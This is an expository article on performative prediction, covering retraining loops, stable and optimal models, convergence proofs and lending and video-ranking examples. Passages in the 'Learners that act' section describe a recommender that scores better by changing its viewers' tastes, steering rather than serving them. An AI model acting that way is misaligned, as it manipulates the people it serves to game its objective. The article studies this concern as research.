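# Performative prediction and auto-induced distributional shift: learning systems that change the data they learn from

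## What it means for a model to change its own data

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the outcomes it predicts or the features it uses to predict them. In the opening example of *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it rates as risky, which makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) adds the examples of election polls, epidemic forecasts, digital ads, traffic estimates, chatbots and AI assistants. A related term, auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), covers any change in a learner's input data that the learner's own behaviour causes, whether or not its job is prediction. In both cases, the operator usually trains the next version on data that the current version helped to produce.

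### What training takes for granted

Most predictive models are trained by supervised learning on a set of past cases, each with some features (an applicant's income, debts and payment record) and an outcome (repaid or defaulted). The cases are drawn from a data distribution, which gives the frequency of every combination of features and outcome in the population. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. Under squared loss, a model that predicts a 0.2 chance of default has a loss of 0.04 if the applicant repays and 0.64 if the applicant defaults. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour (written together as θ), to make the average loss as low as possible.

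A model should have low risk, which is its average loss over the whole population, but we can only compute its average loss over a finite sample. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats the gap between these two averages as a central concern of machine learning. This setup assumes that the population stays the same, so that a bank's applicants next year will come from the same distribution as the sample, whatever model the bank installs.

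When accuracy drops, operators collect newer data and train again. In repeated retraining, called "repeated risk minimization" in the papers, each round trains a model on data produced under the last deployed model and then deploys the new one. If the population stayed the same, every round would return roughly the same model, but if deploying a model changes the population, the next model is fitted to the changed population and changes it a little more when deployed.

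### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues describe how a model changes its own data by replacing the fixed data distribution with a function, the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. For example, a lender that deployed a strict model would, a year later, hold different loans with different default rates than if it had deployed a lenient one. The two resulting distributions are two values of the map. Normally nobody knows the whole map, because the operator deploys one model and sees only the distribution that results.

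The map D(θ) describes how the data change, but not why. Higher interest rates may push borrowers into default, or applicants may rearrange their finances to get a better prediction. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the map also ignores history, since deploying the same model at any time yields the same distribution. This is plainly a simplification for people who have spent two years with a video feed, because their tastes will not immediately return to what they were when the feed changes. Later work has added versions in which the distribution also depends on its earlier state.

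Plenty of shifts have nothing to do with the model. A crash-prediction system that learned from summer driving meets snowy roads in January, and the snow would have come anyway; the example is from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Real deployments usually mix both kinds. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as

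D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that drifts for outside reasons and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its share. With α_t at 0.25, three quarters of the new data respond to the model and a quarter would look the same under any model. The trouble in practice is that an operator sees only the blend. If defaults rise after a bank changes its model, the cause might be the new interest rates or a recession, and telling them apart requires some idea of what would have happened under a different model.

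### Who is in the data, and how they respond

Krueger and colleagues distinguish two ways a recommender can shift its own data. In covariate shift, the mix of people changes. A news outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive off moderate ones without changing anyone's opinions. In concept shift, the same people start to respond differently. Seeing a fake news story makes readers more likely to believe it (the illusory truth effect), and so presumably more interested in similar stories.

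A change in who visits a site can raise its click rate by the same amount as a change in how its visitors behave. Suppose a site has 60 moderate readers, who click on 10% of inflammatory headlines, and 60 partisans, who click on 50%. The overall click rate is 30%. If 40 moderates leave, it rises to 40%, although no remaining reader has changed. If everyone stays and the moderates' rate climbs from 10% to 30%, the overall rate is also 40%. A dashboard that tracks only the overall rate would show the same increase in both cases, but someone who cares about how the site affects people would want to know which one happened.

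### Predictions that confirm or defeat themselves

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes its own outcome more likely and self-negating if it makes that outcome less likely. A platform's prediction that a visitor will like a video can be self-fulfilling, because the platform displays the video prominently and the visitor then watches it. A navigation service's prediction of light traffic on a road can be self-negating, because drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

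Neither self-fulfilling nor self-defeating predictions are good or bad in themselves. A collision alert that works well makes its own warnings false, because drivers brake. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend resources helping them. Each of these pupils who graduates because of that help counts as a prediction error. A harmful self-fulfilling forecast, by contrast, looks accurate. So a good fit to data gathered after deployment is weak evidence that the model learned anything about the outcomes it predicts, and even weaker evidence that using it helped.

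Long before machine learning, economists worried that forecasts could change the outcomes they predicted. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that people would act on an authoritative forecast and so alter the outcome. If the forecaster published a new figure that corrected for this reaction, people would react to that figure too, and each further correction would fail the same way.

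### The 1954 argument

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, argued that a correct public forecast can exist even when publishing it changes the outcome. Let p be the share of the vote that a published poll gives a candidate, and let R(p) be the share the candidate then receives. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p.

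If publishing a poll of p leads to an election result of R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the poll has a bandwagon effect, because each extra ten points in the poll adds five points to the result. Publishing 0.5 leads to a result of 0.55, so the poll was too low, while publishing 0.8 leads to 0.7, so it was too high. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6, so a published poll of 0.6 matches the result.

The general argument doesn't need a formula for R. It only assumes that R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. A vote share lies between 0 and 1, so the result cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. By the intermediate value theorem, the result and the forecast must then be equal at some p from 0 to 1. For several quantities at once, the argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is more general. The argument also covers underdog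 effects, where voters move away from whoever is ahead. If R(p) = 1 − p, for example, a forecast of 0.5 comes true.

If the result does not vary continuously with the published figure, there may be no figure that comes true. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home whenever the poll shows a lead, so that the result is 0.4 if the published figure is above 0.5 and 0.6 otherwise. No published figure can then match the result.

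Even when the reaction is continuous, the theorem proves only that a correct forecast exists. Forecasters can calculate it, as above, if they know R. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that in Grunberg and Modigliani's market model this means knowing every equation, including how far the public will believe the forecast, so forecasters "may never get to know it". They can instead publish a forecast, observe the result and publish that as the next forecast. If R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, starting at 0.5 gives 0.55, 0.575 and 0.5875, halving the distance to the correct forecast of 0.6 each time. This method can fail, however. If R(p) = 1 − p, a first forecast of 0.4 produces 0.6, and republishing 0.6 produces 0.4, so the forecasts alternate between the two and never reach the correct value of 0.5. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the theorem as a claim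 about such sequences of corrections catching up with the public, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a richer setting, markets under uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

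*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a much more positive result. If predictions affect only outcomes, and outcomes stay within fixed bounds, an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, both overall and within many chosen subgroups, without any continuity condition. It gets around the jump by randomising its forecasts. In the example of the supporters who stay at home, a pollster who tosses a coin to choose between publishing 0.50 and 0.51 announces 0.505 on average and sees an average result of 0.5. The gap shrinks as the higher figure moves closer to 0.50.

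Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be very poor. Suppose a forecast is entirely self-fulfilling, so the event's probability is whatever the forecaster announces. Announcing 0.5 is then correct on average, but it makes the event a coin toss, and the average squared loss is 0.25, the highest possible in this case. Announcing 1 is also correct on average, and its loss is zero. But if the event is a borrower's default, announcing 1 makes every borrower default, so a forecast can have a low loss without doing people any good.

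### Learners that act

In the last example a forecaster could lower the loss by choosing which outcome to bring about. Whether a learning system comes to do that depends on how its designers train it, and the vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system through the consequences of its actions. The system, called an agent, observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that takes it from situations to actions; *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return adds up the rewards that follow:

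G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A learner's horizon is the number of future steps whose reward it is trained to maximise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With discounting, the horizon has no sharp cutoff because the weights shrink gradually. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent short-sighted when γ is close to zero. A myopic learner is the extreme case, with γ = 0, and is trained to maximise only the immediate reward of each action.

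Suppose a recommender can show one of two videos. The first suits the viewer's present taste and earns a reward of 1 today and 1 tomorrow. The second cultivates a new taste that is easier for the platform to satisfy, and earns 0.5 today and 2 tomorrow. Myopic training counts only today's reward, so it favours the first video. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two-day totals are 1.9 and 2.3, so training favours the second video, which changes the viewer's taste. Both calculations use the same definition of reward and differ only in their horizon.

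In much of reinforcement learning, a system is meant to change its own data. A robot that tidies a room, for example, changes what its camera sees next. Krueger and colleagues were concerned with systems whose designers did not intend this. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, and its accuracy is not enough to tell which happened. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same distinction within performative prediction, between learning, which lowers the loss by fitting the data better, and steering, which lowers it by changing the data.

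These concerns belong to two lines of research that began separately in 2020. Performative prediction started with the first version of a paper by Perdomo and colleagues, which grew out of statistics and game theory. They studied the stable model that repeated retraining leads to, which is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. They also asked how far it is from the optimal model, which has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces. Krueger and colleagues came from AI safety and asked which training methods lead a learner to exploit its influence when it can.

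Work on performative prediction and auto-induced distributional shift raises three questions about any system that trains on data it has influenced. First, does repeated retraining settle, or do successive versions of the model oscillate or run to an extreme? Second, if it settles, is the result good for the model's loss and for the people in the data? Third, does training reward the influence, so that the system scores better by changing people than by predicting or serving them? The answers vary independently. A lender's model can settle into confirming its own bad predictions even though its training never rewarded causing defaults, and a recommender can score better by changing its viewers long before retraining settles.

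## A lender that retrains its credit model: when retraining settles

Loan applicants who learn what raises their credit score at a bank can change their finances before they apply, for instance by closing a credit line. The bank then retrains its model on these applications, the new model weighs the features differently, and applicants adjust again. Researchers call this strategic classification.

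Perdomo and colleagues gave the applicants a simple rule. Each applicant wants a low predicted risk, but changing a feature has a cost that grows with the square of the change. If the model puts weight θ on a feature, lowering that feature by δ improves the applicant's score by θδ and costs δ²/(2ε), so a larger ε lowers the cost. The best choice is δ = εθ. With a weight of 0.4 and ε = 0.5, the applicant lowers the feature by 0.2, which gains 0.08 and costs 0.04. Lowering it by twice as much would gain 0.16 and cost 0.16, leaving no net benefit. When the bank changes a weight by one unit, every applicant moves the matching feature by ε units. These changes improve applicants' scores without affecting whether they repay.

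### Stable and optimal models

The bank wants a low loss on the applicants it will actually get. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of the model with parameters θ on a single case z, the performative risk is the average loss on the data that deploying the model produces:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ),

where E_{z∼D(θ)} stands for the average over cases z from the distribution D(θ). The parameters appear twice in this formula, since a new model changes both the predictions and the cases that it has to predict. The performatively optimal model makes the performative risk as small as possible:

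θ_PO = arg min_θ E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

The performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data from its own deployment, with those data held fixed:

θ_PS = arg min_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(z; θ).

The bank can check for stability using only its latest loans. It retrains on them and sees whether the new model fits them better than the current one. Checking for optimality is much harder, because the bank would have to know which loans and defaults every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because no other model fits the data from a stable model better, even when another model would have a lower loss once deployed.

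### A coin that follows its forecast

An example from Perdomo and colleagues, which replaces the loan with a biased coin, shows the difference between the two. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 0 or 1. The model predicts that Y = 1 with probability 0.5 + θX, while the true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX. μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. In lending, Y = 1 could be a default, X = +1 could mark a riskier group of borrowers, and the forecast could affect defaults through the interest rate.

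Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Before the bank uses any model, 70% of the riskier group default, so the best fit is θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the group's default rate to 74%, and retraining gives θ = 0.24. The next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, with each round removing four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the predicted and actual default rates are both 75%.

This stable model is perfectly accurate about the default rate, but it doesn't have the lowest loss. If the model predicts a default rate of p and the actual rate is q, the average squared loss is

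q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from the randomness of individual outcomes, which no forecast of the rate can remove. It is largest when q is 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. The second term comes from getting the rate wrong. For the riskier group, the two models compare as follows (the losses for the safer group are identical):

| Model | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Loss from randomness | Loss from a wrong rate | Total loss |
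|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, θ = 1/4 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the group's risk. This makes it less accurate about the default rate it produces, but it also makes defaults more predictable, and the second effect is larger. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a change in loss into learning and steering. Suppose the bank replaces the stable model with the optimal one. On the data it already has, the loss would rise from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so none of the improvement comes from learning. Steering, the effect of the shift in the data, then lowers the loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833. The lower loss doesn't help the riskier borrowers, who now default slightly more often, while the safer group's default rate falls from 25% to 23.3%.

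Repeated retraining doesn't reward this kind of steering, because each round fits a model to existing data and ignores the data that the model will produce. If the bank deployed the optimal model and then retrained, it would get θ = 0.267, most of the way back to the stable model. Suppose the bank instead tried several models on real applicants and kept the one with the lowest loss on the loans made while it was in use. It would then be comparing performative risks, and θ = 1/3 would have a lower risk than θ = 1/4.

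### Three conditions for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if the data do not respond too strongly and the loss has a suitable shape. They measure the response of the data by the sensitivity ε, which is a number such that

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for any two models θ and θ′. The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models' parameters. W is the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions were piles of earth, it would be the least work (amount times distance) that turns one pile into the other. For the strategic applicants, who shift their features by εθ, the ε in their costs is also the sensitivity.

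The loss must be β-smooth, which limits how much a change in the data can tilt it. The gradient of the loss gives its slope as the parameters change, and the best fit is normally where the average gradient is zero. Smoothness means that moving a case by one unit changes the gradient by at most β. (The theorem puts the same limit on how fast the gradient changes with the parameters.)

The loss must also be γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a given change in the data can move its minimum, and so the retrained model. Similarly, a marble resting in a steep bowl moves less when the bowl is tilted slightly than it would in a nearly flat dish.

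Let G(θ) be the model that the bank gets by retraining on the data from θ. Under these conditions,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, and retraining brings any two models closer together.

The proof compares the average gradient at G(θ′) on the data from θ′ and on the data from θ. On the data from θ′, it is zero, because G(θ′) is the best fit to those data. The data from θ are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ away, so by smoothness the average gradient there has size at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. By strong convexity, a point where the gradient has size s is at most s/γ from the minimum, which on the data from θ is G(θ). Dividing by γ therefore gives the inequality. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeatedly applying a map that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor converges to the only point that the map leaves unchanged, which for retraining is the stable model.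 After t rounds, the distance to it is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the initial distance.

Suppose β = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.3, so the factor is 0.6. A model that starts one unit away from the stable model is within 0.01 of it after ten rounds. With ε = 0.45 the factor is 0.9, and the model is guaranteed to be that close only after 44 rounds. At ε = 0.5 the factor is 1, and convergence is no longer guaranteed. Even ten rounds may be too many for a bank, because it can take years to observe the default rate under a new model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out.

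Retraining can also overshoot and still settle. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, use a travel-time forecast that discourages drivers from setting out when it predicts a long trip. Suppose that rain would add 12 minutes to a drive, but that each extra minute in the forecast keeps enough drivers away to shorten the drive by 0.2 minutes. Successive models predict rain delays of 12, 9.6, 10.08 and 9.984 minutes, and the predictions settle at 10. In this example the stable model is also optimal, because it predicts the travel time exactly. Its loss is zero, so steering drivers' behavior could not lower it.

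To get under the threshold, a bank can raise γ by adding a penalty for large parameters during training, a technique called regularisation. Measuring the parameters in different units doesn't help, because rescaling changes ε, β and γ together and leaves εβ/γ the same, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note. But regularisation changes the model as well as the speed of convergence. If the penalty is large enough, all the weights are close to zero and every applicant gets nearly the same score, so the model is very stable but not very useful. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that extra regularisation may remove the meaningful stable models.

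### How retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that each condition is needed, by constructing cases where retraining fails when only that one is missing.

In one of these, a bank makes a single forecast θ of the default rate for a group of borrowers. If the forecast is at least 0.5, the bank gives the group so much help that nobody defaults. Otherwise, everybody defaults. A forecast of 0 leads to universal default, so retraining gives 1. The bank then helps the group, nobody defaults, and retraining gives 0. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Every new model fits the latest data perfectly, but has a squared loss of 1, the worst possible, as soon as the bank deploys it. A forecast of 0.5 would have the lowest achievable loss, 0.25, but no forecast is stable, including this one. No finite ε describes this reaction, because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast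 can move the default rate from 1 to 0.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common because schools, doctors and other decision-makers often act on a cutoff. They also show that choosing at random among several models can give a form of stability however the population reacts. A cutoff makes a jump for the person who crosses it, but not necessarily for the whole population. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, describe a government that subsidises everyone below a certain poverty score. A slightly different model moves only a few people across the line, so the sensitivity depends on the share of people a small change affects. If a bank's applicants have widely spread scores, its data may therefore respond smoothly to the model even though its decisions are all-or-nothing.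 The jump remains when many people share the same score, as in the example with a single forecast.

Retraining can fail even when the reaction is smooth and extremely weak. Suppose the loss is βyθ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and that deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero and any slope puts the best fit at one of the endpoints. If the bank deploys θ = 0.5, the outcome is slightly positive, the loss increases with θ, and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome slightly negative, so the next fit is +1, and the models alternate between the two extremes for any ε above zero. The model θ = 0 is both stable and optimal, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there. A loss that is strongly convex but has a sharp corner, and so is not smooth, can produce a similar alternation.

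Even when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, retraining can keep moving the model in the same direction without settling if ε is too large. For squared loss with an outcome of y = 1 + εθ, β equals γ, so the threshold is ε = 1. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2. With ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and no stable model exists. With ε = 2, it gives 1, 3, 7 and 15. The theorem's threshold therefore cannot be any higher in general, although retraining may converge on a particular problem even when ε is well above it.

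### How far the stable model is from the optimum

If the loss changes by at most L when the data move by one unit, Perdomo and colleagues show that any stable model and any optimal model satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The bound comes from a trade-off between learning and steering. Let d be the distance between the two models. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one worsens the fit to the stable model's data by at least (γ/2)d², because of strong convexity. The resulting shift in the data can reduce the loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so this reduction must be at least as large as the worsening in fit. Hence (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ. In the coin example, γ is 2 and L is 1, so with ε = 0.2 the two models can be at most 0.2 apart. The actual distance is 0.083.

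This is reassuring when ε is small, but retraining can also converge to a bad model. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give a version of the coin with no bias of its own, so that μ = 0 and the performative risk is 0.25 + (1 − 2ε)θ². Take ε = 0.8, still below the threshold of 1. A model with θ = 0.5 predicts one outcome with certainty and is right 90% of the time, for a loss of 0.10. Because the outcome occurs only 90% of the time, retraining lowers θ to 0.4. The coin then becomes less biased, so the next fit is 0.32, and θ keeps shrinking towards 0, where the coin is fair and the loss is 0.25. Retraining has converged, as the theorem guarantees, but to the model with the highest performative risk. The bound does not rule this out, because it allows a distance of 0.8 and the models at θ = 0 and θ = 0.5 are only 0.5 apart.

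If the coin stands for default, though, the lower loss would not mean fewer defaults. The model with θ = 0.5 leads 90% of one group and 10% of the other to default, while under the stable model half of each group defaults. If the groups are the same size, the total number of defaults is the same under both models.

### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit dataset from Kaggle, the machine-learning competition site. They used ten features for each of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Three of these features could change in response to the model: the use of existing credit lines, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The others, such as age, stayed fixed. The bank's model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability of default. After each deployment, a program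 changed the three features from x to x − εθ and retrained the model on the result.

For small values of ε, retraining converged within a few rounds, and for large values it diverged. In a version with two features, the successive models oscillated when ε was large. Taking a single gradient step per round instead of fully retraining produced the same pattern, but convergence was slower.

Only one of the tested values, ε = 0.01, lay within the theorem's guarantee for full retraining. The regularisation gave a γ of about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the guarantee ends somewhere below ε = 0.027. None of the values lay within the guarantee for the version with single gradient steps. The simulation therefore suggests that the theorem is conservative, as expected of a bound that has to hold for every distribution map with a given sensitivity.

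The simulation is much weaker evidence about real banks, because the researchers assumed how applicants would respond instead of observing it. Every simulated applicant knows the model's exact weights and shifts each of the three features by the same amount as everyone else, even if the bank would have accepted them anyway. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an alternative in which only rejected applicants change, by copying some feature values from other people. They know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of different models. Collecting one would mean deploying many models on real people, which is expensive and may be unethical, and the data would still cover only the models that had been tried.

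### Defaults that the bank never sees

The theorem also assumes that the bank observes every outcome, but the bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that these missing outcomes can make retraining fail even if applicants do not respond to the model.

In their example there are two kinds of applicant, and all of them would repay. The common kind makes up 90% of the population and the rare kind 10%. The model has a single parameter, which ranges from 0 to 3. Increasing it raises the predicted chance of repayment for the rare kind and lowers it equally for the common kind. At 0, everyone gets a prediction of 50%, which is also the minimum the bank requires for a loan. If the bank could see all outcomes, the best fit would be 0, because any higher value worsens the predictions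 for the common kind more than it improves those for the rare kind.

But if the bank starts with any value above 0, it lends only to the rare kind, who all repay. The model that best fits these loans has the highest possible value, 3, which gives the rare kind a 95% chance of repayment and the common kind 5%. Every later retraining returns the same model. This model is as far as possible from the right answer, but the bank never sees evidence against it because it no longer lends to the common kind.

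Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the features of rejected applicants, which the bank does have. The bank sets a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repayment, then trains the model against roughly the worst case between those limits. They prove that this keeps retraining within a bounded distance of the stable model that full information would give. The bound is tighter when the bank rejects fewer people or can set narrower limits. In their lending simulation, the method gave results close to those of retraining with every outcome visible. But if the bank knows almost nothing about the people it rejects, its limits are close to 0 and 1 and the guarantee is weak.

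### Training on samples and searching for the optimum

So far each round has used the whole distribution D(θ), but a real bank has data on only a limited number of loans. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters a little after each case. With "greedy" deployment, the bank releases the adjusted model after every case. With "lazy" deployment, it makes many adjustments on data from the same deployed model before releasing a new one. Both methods converge to the stable model under the same condition as before, ε < γ/β. With greedy deployment, the average squared distance to the stable model shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, which is the usual rate when the model does not affect the data. Lazy deployment needs fewer releases than greedy deployment but more data.

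Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic compare greedy and lazy deployment in a simulation where a model estimates an average that moves with the estimate. Greedy deployment did better when the estimate had a weak influence on the average. Lazy deployment coped better with strong influence and a poor starting point, and it used 200 deployments, compared with 50,000 for greedy deployment. A bank that needs approval for every new credit model could not use the greedy method even where it does better.

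Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of deployments further. If the model has d parameters and the bank tolerates an excess loss of δ, their method needs roughly d log(1/δ) deployments. It finds a set of models that is stable when the bank chooses among them at random. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models' parameters gives a single stable model, even when the ratio is exactly 1 and ordinary retraining may never settle.

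All of these methods look for a stable model. To find the optimal one, the bank has to account for how its choice changes the data, which means rewarding steering. One approach is to deploy slightly different models, measure the loss of each on its own data, and move toward lower loss. This works if the performative risk has a single valley. According to a result that Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic review, a single valley is guaranteed for some well-behaved distribution maps if ε is below γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining. In the coin example, the valley turns into a hill once ε passes 0.5.

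If there may be several valleys, the bank has to search more widely, but it doesn't have to try every model. After each deployment it sees the resulting loans in full, so it can calculate the loss any other model would have had on them. The only unknown is how much the data would shift, and the sensitivity ε limits that. Suppose the bank has deployed the stable model in the coin example, with θ = 0.25 and a loss of 0.1875. On the same data, the model θ = 0 has a loss of 0.25. Deploying it could shift the data enough to lower its loss by at most Lε × 0.25 = 0.05, to 0.20. That is still above 0.1875, so the bank can reject the model without deploying it. For θ = 1/3, the same calculation gives a lowest possible loss of 0.178, which is below 0.1875, so this model is worth trying. The method needs a reliable value for ε, which in practice the bank would have to estimate.

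The other approach is to model mathematically how applicants respond. The bank might assume that applicants follow the rule x − εθ, estimate ε from a few deployments, and then compute the optimum. This takes far less data, but its accuracy depends on the assumption. If some applicants improve their scores by paying off debts, for example, they also become more likely to repay, and a bank that treats every change as manipulation will choose the wrong model. Past loans may not be enough to correct the mistake because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, data from a single deployed model contain only one prediction for each kind of applicant. The bank therefore cannot in general learn from them how the same applicant would have fared with a different prediction.

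## Retraining when the model's influence is strong: video ranking and model-written text

The convergence theorem for lenders requires the data to respond only weakly to the model. A video platform may well break that condition, because it puts the videos with the longest predicted watch times in the most prominent places, and much of the watch time comes from that placement. Hardt shows that retraining can still converge in this case, and can even rank the videos correctly, if some of the watch time doesn't depend on the model.

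### A model of watch time

Let f(x) be the predicted watch time of video x. Hardt assumes that when the platform deploys f, the average watch time is

αf*(x) + βf(x).

The function f* is the stable signal, meaning whatever draws viewers to a video regardless of the platform's predictions, such as the video's quality (Hardt's example), and α is its strength. β measures the feedback, so each extra predicted minute adds β minutes of actual watching. (This is not the smoothness constant β in the lending theorem.) We can read all these quantities as minutes above or below some baseline, so that negative values make sense.

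The platform trains with squared loss plus a penalty of δf(x)² on large predictions. Let m = αf* + βf_t be a video's average watch time under the current model f_t. The new prediction a for that video has to minimise

(a − m)² + δa².

The derivative, 2(a − m) + 2δa, is zero at a = m/(1 + δ), which gives the update

f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ).

Retraining returns the model unchanged when f = αf*/(1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the distance to that model by |β|/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any starting point if |β| is below 1 + δ. A large enough penalty δ can therefore offset any amount of feedback β. Regularisation normally keeps a model from fitting the noise in a small sample, but this calculation has no sampling noise, so the penalty only weakens the feedback loop.

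For a video with αf* = 1 and β = 1.5, suppose the initial prediction is 0. With the penalty at δ = 1, the next predictions are 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156, and they approach 2. Without the penalty, they are 1, 2.5 and 4.75 and grow without limit.

The penalty also removes the influence of the first model. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and video B a signal of only 0.5, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 4 for B:

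| Round | A, with penalty | B, with penalty | A, no penalty | B, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 2.27 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 1.53 | 20.8 | 56.0 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | none | none |

With the penalty, A overtakes B in the sixth round. Without it, B stays ahead forever because the feedback amplifies the first model's mistake faster than the signal corrects it.

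The platform can measure the feedback before convergence. With the penalty, A's prediction rises by 0.5 in the first round and by 0.375 in the second. The ratio of these steps, 0.75, must equal β/(1 + δ), so β = 1.5. The update formula then gives a signal of 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0 = 1. In practice, the platform would be dividing one noisy difference by another. Hardt also points out that the ratio no longer isolates β if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds for outside reasons.

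### The ranking survives, the numbers do not

The penalised model's predictions of watch time are badly wrong. When it predicts 2 minutes for video A, people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes. But its predictions are proportional to the signal, so it ranks the videos correctly. In Hardt's terms, retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size. As noted in the lending section, a heavy penalty can give every applicant nearly the same score. That would ruin a forecast of defaults, but shrinking all the scores in the same proportion doesn't change a ranking.

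We could use β to calculate the model that is stable without the penalty, αf*/(1 − β), but this model ranks the best videos last. It predicts −2 for video A and −4 for a video with twice the signal. The prediction for video A is perfectly accurate, because 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −2, and the model is also performatively optimal if the random variation in watch time is the same under every model. Unpenalised retraining would never reach this model, because each round moves further away from it. Starting from −1.9, the prediction for video A becomes −1.85 and then −1.775.

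If only the order matters, the platform can drop the penalty and rescale all its predictions after each round to keep their overall size at 1. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions converge to the direction of the signal for any positive β, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. Convergence can be slow. In Hardt's example, a click is 90% display ranking and 10% item quality. The tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal is then guaranteed to be multiplied by at most 0.9 each round, so reducing it by nine tenths can take 22 rounds.

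All of this assumes that the response β is the same for every video. Suppose video C has a signal of 1 and a β of 0.5, while video D has a signal of 0.8 but a β of 1.5, perhaps because its striking thumbnail works well in a prominent place. With δ = 1, retraining settles at 0.67 for C and 1.6 for D, so D ranks above C despite its weaker signal. Only a penalty δ above 4.5 would rank C first. Alternatively, the platform could work out β separately for each video from two rounds of retraining, as above, and rank the videos by the signals it recovers.

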